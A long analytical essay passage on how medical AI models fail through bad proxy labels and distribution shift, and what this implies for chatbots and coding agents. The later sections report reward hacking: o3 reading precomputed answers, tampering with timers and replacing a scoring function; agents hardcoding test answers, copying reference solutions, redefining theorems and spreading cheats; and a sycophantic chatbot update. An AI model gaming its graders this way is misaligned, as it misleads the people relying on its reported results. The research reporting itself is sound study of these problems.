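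We can infer almost nothing about the error rate from these two numbers. Of 100,000 patients whose coverage the insurer ended, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would review the other 99,800 denials. If all of those were correct, the error rate would be 0.18%, and if all were wrong, it would be 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests the true rate is below 90%. But many such patients may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can.

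High reversal rates are also common where nH Predict played no part. According to figures Potter cites, all private Medicare plans together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. A reversal shows that the denial was wrong, or at least that the insurer could not defend it, but not whether an algorithm, a doctor or a missing form was responsible.

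### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict denied anyone care they needed. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim decided that federal law displaces most of the plaintiffs' claims, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge later confirmed that these claims cover only breaches of the plan's own terms. A trial would therefore be about whether UnitedHealth gave members the kind of decision its documents promised. The plaintiffs could win even if the predictions were accurate, though their accuracy might matter as evidence.

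The case may still produce the best evidence about the tool. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgment, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of all affected members. In its September 2026 answer, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not yet certified a class.

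### Which hospitals test their models

Recalls and lawsuits catch so few failures that hospitals' own checks matter a great deal. The best-known figures on these checks come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* analysis by Nong and colleagues, based on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the roughly 2,400 hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, probably because building and testing models need similar skills. Hospitals that predicted inpatient risks tested more often than those that used models for billing or for outpatient follow-up, the category that includes the cost algorithm.

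The next year's survey showed some improvement. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Among hospitals that used them, the share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Including hospitals that had tested only a few models, the 2024 figures were 82% and 74%. Most of the remaining hospitals said they didn't know (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias), although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

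The averages hide large differences. The table gives the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
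| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% |

From 2023 to 2024, accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in hospitals that belong to systems and fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones. Fewer independent hospitals use predictive models at all (37%, compared with 86% of system hospitals), which limits the number of patients affected. But those that do usually buy them ready-made, and Nong said in a press release that such models may be designed for patients very unlike the hospital's own. The hospitals most exposed to distribution shift are therefore among the least likely to check for it. They are presumably also the least able to retrain a model locally, which improved some of the sepsis alerts.

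These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test their models. About half of the hospitals responded, and those that test may have been more likely to respond. Nobody checked the answers. The matching 83% among for-profit hospitals looks odd and may mean that a few large chains gave the same answer for all their sites. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed the 2025 survey and found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI, but it did not report on local testing.

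A bigger problem is that local tests of accuracy and bias can miss a wrong label completely, though they are good at finding distribution shift. The survey gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, and equal false positive rates across groups as an example of bias. Analysts usually calculate all of these against the model's own label. A hospital could have checked the cost algorithm against its patients' actual costs, separately for Black and White patients, found nothing wrong, and truthfully reported in the survey that it had tested for accuracy and bias.

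### Rules for devices and decision support

The FDA clears most AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test prospectively whether it works in patients. Gaps in the evidence for one device can pass to its successors. The route is poor at catching a wrong label, because a new model with the same wrong label as an old one is equivalent to it. It catches a shifted population only if the manufacturer's test data happen to include patients like those the device will be used on. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on the data and documentation that makers of AI-enabled devices should supply, according to Healthcare Brew. Its draft on pulse oximeters goes further by limiting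 differences in performance between skin tones.

Software that advises doctors is exempt from the device rules if it meets four conditions in the Cures Act. It must not analyze images or signals, and it must work with medical information about a patient, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis does not qualify and therefore counts as a device. The agency relaxed other parts of its interpretation in January 2026, including how it treats software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

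The last condition assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In the online experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighting what a biased model had relied on hardly improved clinicians' diagnoses, which is evidence against this assumption. Doctors would also struggle to notice that a model was trained on the wrong label, because an explanation can show which inputs raised a patient's score but doesn't usually show that the score predicts billing codes.

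### Disclosure and discrimination

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required companies that sell certified health record software to give users a standard description of each predictive model they supply. The description covers the model's purpose, inputs and output, how well the training data represent the patients the model is meant for, and the results of any outside tests. The rule doesn't require models to be approved or to perform well in those tests.

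The required description would have helped hospitals assess Epic's first sepsis model. They could have compared the training patients with their own, and an alert reader might have asked why the model learned from billing codes. But someone at the hospital has to read the description and understand its implications, and hospitals that don't test their models probably have few people who can do this. The rule also doesn't cover insurers' tools such as nH Predict. In December 2025, as part of wider cuts to its rules for medical record software, the health department proposed dropping these requirements, which would again leave hospitals dependent on what vendors chose to tell them.

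The anti-discrimination rule is the only one of these American rules that might have caught the cost algorithm. It applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to tools that support decisions about care. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They also must not discriminate through any such tool, whatever its inputs.

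The cost algorithm used age and sex, so the rule would have required a hospital to examine it. The hospital would naturally have started with those two inputs, but the algorithm didn't use race. Finding the racial gap required comparing the scores with patients' illnesses, and the rule doesn't specify that test or any other. The rule would do even less about a distribution shift that harmed everyone equally, or about a sepsis label that was wrong for all groups.

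Medicare's guidance is the most relevant to the nH Predict allegations. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but can't end care based on the prediction alone. The guidance addresses the use of a model as a rule, whatever the model's label or training data. Who would enforce it is less clear, but patients may have to rely largely on the agency because Judge Tunheim limited the lawsuit to the terms of the plan.

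### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more of developers. It treats several medical uses as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, emergency triage, and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services. The Act does not cover the UK's Transplant Benefit Score. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that represent the people and setting the system is for, a requirement aimed at distribution shift, and must monitor the system after launch.

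The Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. No American rule addresses the gap between label and target so directly. The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to uses such as triage from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Much of the requirement's effect will also depend on how closely assessors read the answers. The developers of the cost algorithm could have met it by writing that spending measures need, unless someone asked them for evidence.

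## What carries over to general AI systems

The developers of the cost algorithm wanted to predict patients' health needs, but they had data on costs and trained their model to predict those instead. Companies that build chatbots and coding agents face the same problem, so the medical cases may be evidence about those systems too. The argument for this has four premises.

1. People seldom have a record of the thing they want, the target.
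2. The proxy they use instead tracks the target only on average.
3. Optimizing the proxy, or acting on it, brings out the cases where the two differ.
4. Tests scored on the proxy can't reveal the difference.

If all four hold, a system can do better on every test while getting worse at its job. The cost algorithm illustrates most of this. The hospital had no direct record of need, spending tracked need only on average, and checking the algorithm's predictions against spending would have revealed no problem. But the medical cases offer little evidence about the effects of optimizing a proxy hard, because nobody in them did so. A hospital that offers a program to the top 3% of its patients is selecting mildly compared with a training process that tries many outputs and reinforces the ones that score highest.

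### Goodhart's law in the medical cases

The third premise is a version of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization reaches a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Extreme height, for instance, can come with medical conditions that make it hard to run. Causal Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws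 for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because they contain more information. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart happens when someone games the measure.

The medical failures fit these categories unevenly.

| Failure | Variant | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost as a label for need | Regressional | Ranking by cost favors people whose spending is high for their level of illness |
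| Five-year limit in the liver score | Extremal, loosely | The measure stops counting for the patients with the most years to gain |
| Asthma as a sign of low risk | Causal | Early, intensive treatment probably lowered the risk, and sending patients home removes it |
| Doctors' orders as inputs to the sepsis alert | Causal | An order follows a doctor's suspicion, so reacting to it finds nobody new |
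| Hospital markings on X-rays | Causal | The marking goes with pneumonia only because one hospital had more of it |
| Holding patients to a predicted length of stay (alleged) | Causal | Ending payment on the predicted day doesn't make anyone recover by then |
| Sepsis codes after the payment change | Adversarial, probably | Hospitals had a financial reason to record more sepsis |
| Pulse oximeters, the kidney model's errors for women, EuroSCORE's drift, fever during the pandemic | None | The instrument or model met people or conditions unlike those behind it |

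Goodhart's law covers the specification failures but not the ones caused by distribution shift, so not every failed medical model is an example of it. It fits even some of the specification failures only loosely. The five-year limit was wrong on the day the transplant service adopted it, before anyone had put pressure on the measure. In the only adversarial case, people did the gaming, not a model.

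*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because you can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to discount a high score. But to discount spending correctly in the cost algorithm, an analyst has to know how spending relates to illness in each group of patients, which requires the measurements of illness that were missing in the first place.

### When more optimization does harm

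An imperfect proxy can still be worth optimizing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the difference between the proxy and the goal, meaning how often that difference is very large. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage.

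Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to discrepancies that depend on the goal. Suppose both quantities follow bell curves with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If someone keeps only the cases whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m, then

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, about three-quarters of a very high proxy score reflects the goal. Raising the threshold keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the cases above it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

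In their other example, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and is largest where the goal is smallest. The average value of the goal is then about (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy, m is the selection threshold, and k describes the shape of the tail. If k is 3, doubling the threshold cuts this average to a quarter, so stricter selection makes the result worse.

Suppose, for example, that one computer program in 1,000 cheats and gets a perfect score, and that honest programs always score lower. If someone accepts the top 3% of programs, about one in 30 of those will be a cheat. If someone generates 1,000 programs and keeps only the best, it will be a cheat 63% of the time, or 99% of the time with 5,000 programs. Cheats this rare would hardly matter when selecting the way hospitals do with risk scores, but they would dominate the results of a long search.

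AI researchers had studied these failures before today's agents existed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the expected pattern, in which optimizing a proxy first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* examined reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer and then grade another model's answers during training. It left out adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the grader, because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to do this, and it cautioned that its results might not hold once models were. Researchers in those years also described goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. This is closer to underspecification than to a wrong label, since the two goals lead to different behavior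 only when conditions change.

### A chatbot rewarded for approval

The closest match to the medical cases is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such a model. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

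The new signal was a sensible proxy, because OpenAI can't easily record whether an answer was good for the user, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

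The pre-release tests missed the sycophancy. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the measures included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this test scored the model on the proxy. OpenAI's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and the company overruled them because the numbers were positive.

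OpenAI's account is frank, but it comes from the company itself, which calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes no experiment like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues, who retrained a model with only the label changed. There is therefore good evidence that the thumbs signal was one cause, but only weak evidence that it was the main one. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, a flaw similar to the liver score's five-year limit.

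Approval is an especially doubtful proxy when people can't judge what they are approving. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the better models from the worse ones, while the laypeople rated all the models favorably. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, and the laypeople were mostly young and well educated, but a company that trained on ratings like the laypeople's would learn little about medical accuracy.

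### Agents that exploit their tests

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found many examples in OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write fast numerical code. Its code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. The code also interfered with the timer, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

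METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, possibly because the second set let it see the whole scoring program. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan described above followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. People who tried METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one comparable case among them. METR adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

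The cost algorithm could not have answered METR's question, because its only information about what the hospital wanted was the costs its developers gave it. But o3 could describe the target correctly and still pursue the proxy, so a better understanding of the goal doesn't by itself solve the problem.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested the fourth premise directly. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. The researchers held back a second set of tests that combined the same features as a real user would. The measure of reward hacking is

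Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests could distinguish good programs from bad ones. For tasks under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points. For tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the answers to the visible tests. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap.

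Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad if the term implies cheating. A program whose parts work separately but fail together may just be poorly written, and weaker models had larger gaps, as you would expect if lack of skill explained much of the gap. This distinction hardly affects the argument from medicine, because the cost algorithm wasn't cheating either, and in both cases the score on the proxy greatly overstated how well the system did its job.

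### Is cheating becoming more common?

The trend has recently reversed on at least one test. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents had passed SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. It counted a violation only if the record showed a way around the test, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect on the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation.

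| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

In many of the violations, the coding agents looked up the reference solution in the project's saved history. This is a form of leakage, like the use of antibiotic orders as inputs to the sepsis alert, except that Epic's developers supplied those orders, whereas the agents searched for the solutions themselves.

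On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate dropped from 67% to 11%, so the fall is not just a result of the newer models passing fewer tasks. But the runs didn't all give agents the same access to project histories or the internet, so the comparison can't show how much the models themselves changed. METR warned in 2025 that punishing the cheating a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Luo and colleagues' method would catch some hidden cheating because it covers the agent's actions as well as its explanations, but it requires evidence of intent.

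Luo and colleagues also tried to repair some of the tasks. Blocking the route an agent had used was sometimes not enough, because the agent could get the same answer by another route. Removing age from the liver score could fail for the same reason. The final software repairs held against every attempt they evaluated, and the agents could still pass legitimately.

How often agents cheat also depends on the task. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems, but most runs on another benchmark were flagged. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training examples to match test questions they had failed. GPT models rarely cheated, and when they did, they usually reran the same recipe until chance produced a better score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Optimization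 therefore tends to expose the gap, but the strength of this tendency varies a great deal between models and tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. (This is Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, not the Mount Sinai researcher who simulated retraining.) Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

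When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only four of 68 agents in teams cheated when theirs did not.

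Seeing an accepted cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents whose record included one from a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. A warning from an honest agent worked better than rejection, especially if no cheat had yet been accepted.

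In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

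A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can spread among AI agents without anyone planting the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. One agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic grader accepted the proof. The library stored every accepted proof, so other agents looking for good techniques found the fake ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

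None of the documented clinical failures involves one model learning a trick from another model's output. Clinical models can degrade one another's training data, as the Mount Sinai simulations showed, but only because staff act on the predictions and change patients' outcomes.

### Medical advice from language models

Language models that give medical advice are a useful middle case because the setting is medical but the system is general. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, chosen at random. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or health website.

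The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full description directly. When people described the illness in their own words, the models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of the people using a model named one in their final answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. The models alone were right about where to seek help 56.3% of the time. The people using them were right at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

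More than half of the knowledge was therefore lost between the model and its user. People left out symptoms, and when a model suggested two or three conditions, they often picked the wrong one. The same gap between prediction and decision occurs when nurses ignore a correct alert.

The usual tests did not predict how well the models would work with real users. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the score was above 80% while the result among real users was below 20%. Testing with simulated patients, played by a language model, wasn't much better. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. The three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Newer models know more medicine, but they would also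 have to be better at drawing out what patients leave unsaid, because lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of two newer triage tools, found them strongest at conversation and at writing summaries. Clinicians gave the lowest ratings to the tools' diagnoses, their triage advice and whether they asked enough questions.

### A disputed test of emergency advice

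OpenAI launched a consumer health service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of responses to emergencies, the service told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. It also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

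The 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 responses. Those responses were to versions of only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate for ketoacidosis is five in 32, or 16%. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis and other textbook emergencies, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

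In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models and varied only the format.

| How the case was put | How the model answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test prompt | One of four letters, with reasons | 17% |
| In a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
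| In a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

Most of the free-text answers were conditional. A model might tell a diabetic patient to check their blood sugar at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. The scoring recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

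So the test's answer key is itself a debatable proxy for good advice. The same problem arose with sepsis, where a model's measured accuracy depended on whose definition the researchers used. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. They haven't shown that the service is safe, because they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself and only one physician did the reviewing.

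Another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues looks more like a shortcut. When the description added that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the advice changed in 13% of borderline cases, up from 3%. Their reassurance may be slightly informative, so some change could be reasonable, and nearly all of the changed advice was still medically acceptable. The study found no significant difference by race, but it could not rule out a bias large enough to matter. Its uncertainty range for the gap in under-triage ran from 8 points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher.

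Other studies show that results depend heavily on the model and the illness. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots rarely missed psychiatric emergencies but often exaggerated the urgency of milder cases. People also make many errors without help. According to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases across studies, while language models on their own averaged 58% to 70%. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found no study that attributed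 a serious harm to the tools, but studies of a few hundred assessments could easily miss rare harms.

### How a risk score differs from an agent

Once trained, a risk score applies the same formula to every patient and doesn't try out different actions to see which one improves its measured performance. The agents in *SpecBench* did something close to that when they wrote a program, ran the tests and revised the program over many steps. An agent can also tamper with the grader. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the function that scored its work with one that always returned a perfect result. The sepsis alert can influence its own evaluation only through staff, when they respond to an alert by ordering the tests that count toward a diagnosis.

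A risk score also gives the same output for the same inputs, whether in a validation study or on a ward. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models often detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently as a result. Running a model silently before launch, as hospitals did with the sepsis alerts, may therefore be less informative for a chatbot than for a risk score.

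The objective of a risk score is usually easier to inspect and repair than that of a general AI system. The cost algorithm had one label, and replacing it removed most of the racial gap. OpenAI combines many reward signals, and the model's behavior depends on how each is weighted. OpenAI could withdraw the April update, but no single label explained the model's behavior.

Finally, a risk score does harm only when someone acts on it, while a chatbot speaks directly to the patient, and an agent can change files or send messages before anyone has looked. In principle this makes general systems more dangerous, but clinicians' review of risk scores was a weak safeguard too. Doctors corrected little of the cost algorithm's racial gap, and clinicians in an experiment often followed a biased model.

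### Does the medical record understate the problem?

The argument that these failures carry over to general AI systems is that the medical models were the easy version of the problem. The cost algorithm and the sepsis alert optimized weakly, took no actions and had no way to influence their tests, yet they did harm, and hospitals took years to notice. Systems that search for high scores should find more of the gaps between proxy and target, including gaps that no developer knew about, and some will also be better at hiding what they find.

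The best reply is that the abilities that let an agent exploit a proxy also let it understand the target. Nobody could tell the cost algorithm that spending was only a stand-in for need, but a language model can follow an instruction to report a faulty test, as Claude Opus 5.5 did every time. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, and confirmed cheating on SWE-Bench Pro fell sharply in the latest models. These results show that more capable systems do not always cheat more. They are weaker evidence that the problem is going away, because o3 understood the target and ignored it, and because a fall in detected cheating could partly reflect better concealment.

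The mechanism of failure may be worse in general AI systems, but so far there is more measured harm from clinical models. Obermeyer and colleagues counted real patients who were sicker than others with the same score. Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from tests, where the harm is a misleading grade, and METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign because it was easy to spot.

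### Does it overstate the problem?

The well-known medical cases are a biased sample, because researchers investigated those models for being widely used and looking suspicious. Nobody knows what share of deployed models have a badly chosen label. Good labels are also unusually hard to find in medicine, where need, benefit and the start of sepsis are difficult to define, let alone record. It is easier to judge code, which a programmer can run, or a proof, which a mathematician can check. Software companies can also correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update within days.

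Checkable tasks reduce the problem, but the check is a proxy unless it covers everything the user cares about. Every agent in *SpecBench* did well on the tests it could see. The DeepMind agents satisfied a proof checker, which is about as strict as a grader can be, by changing what the theorem meant. The checker was correct about the statement it received, and the mistake was accepting that statement as the original conjecture.

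OpenAI's speed offers only limited reassurance about other failures, because flattery is obvious to the person receiving it and ChatGPT had a vast number of users who could notice it. No single doctor or patient could see the cost algorithm's bias. Researchers found it only by using a separate measure of health to compare thousands of people with equal scores. If a chatbot gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of users, no single conversation would reveal it either, and thumbs-up ratings might stay high in every group. Finding the gap would take the same kind of study, with an independent measure of whether the advice was right.
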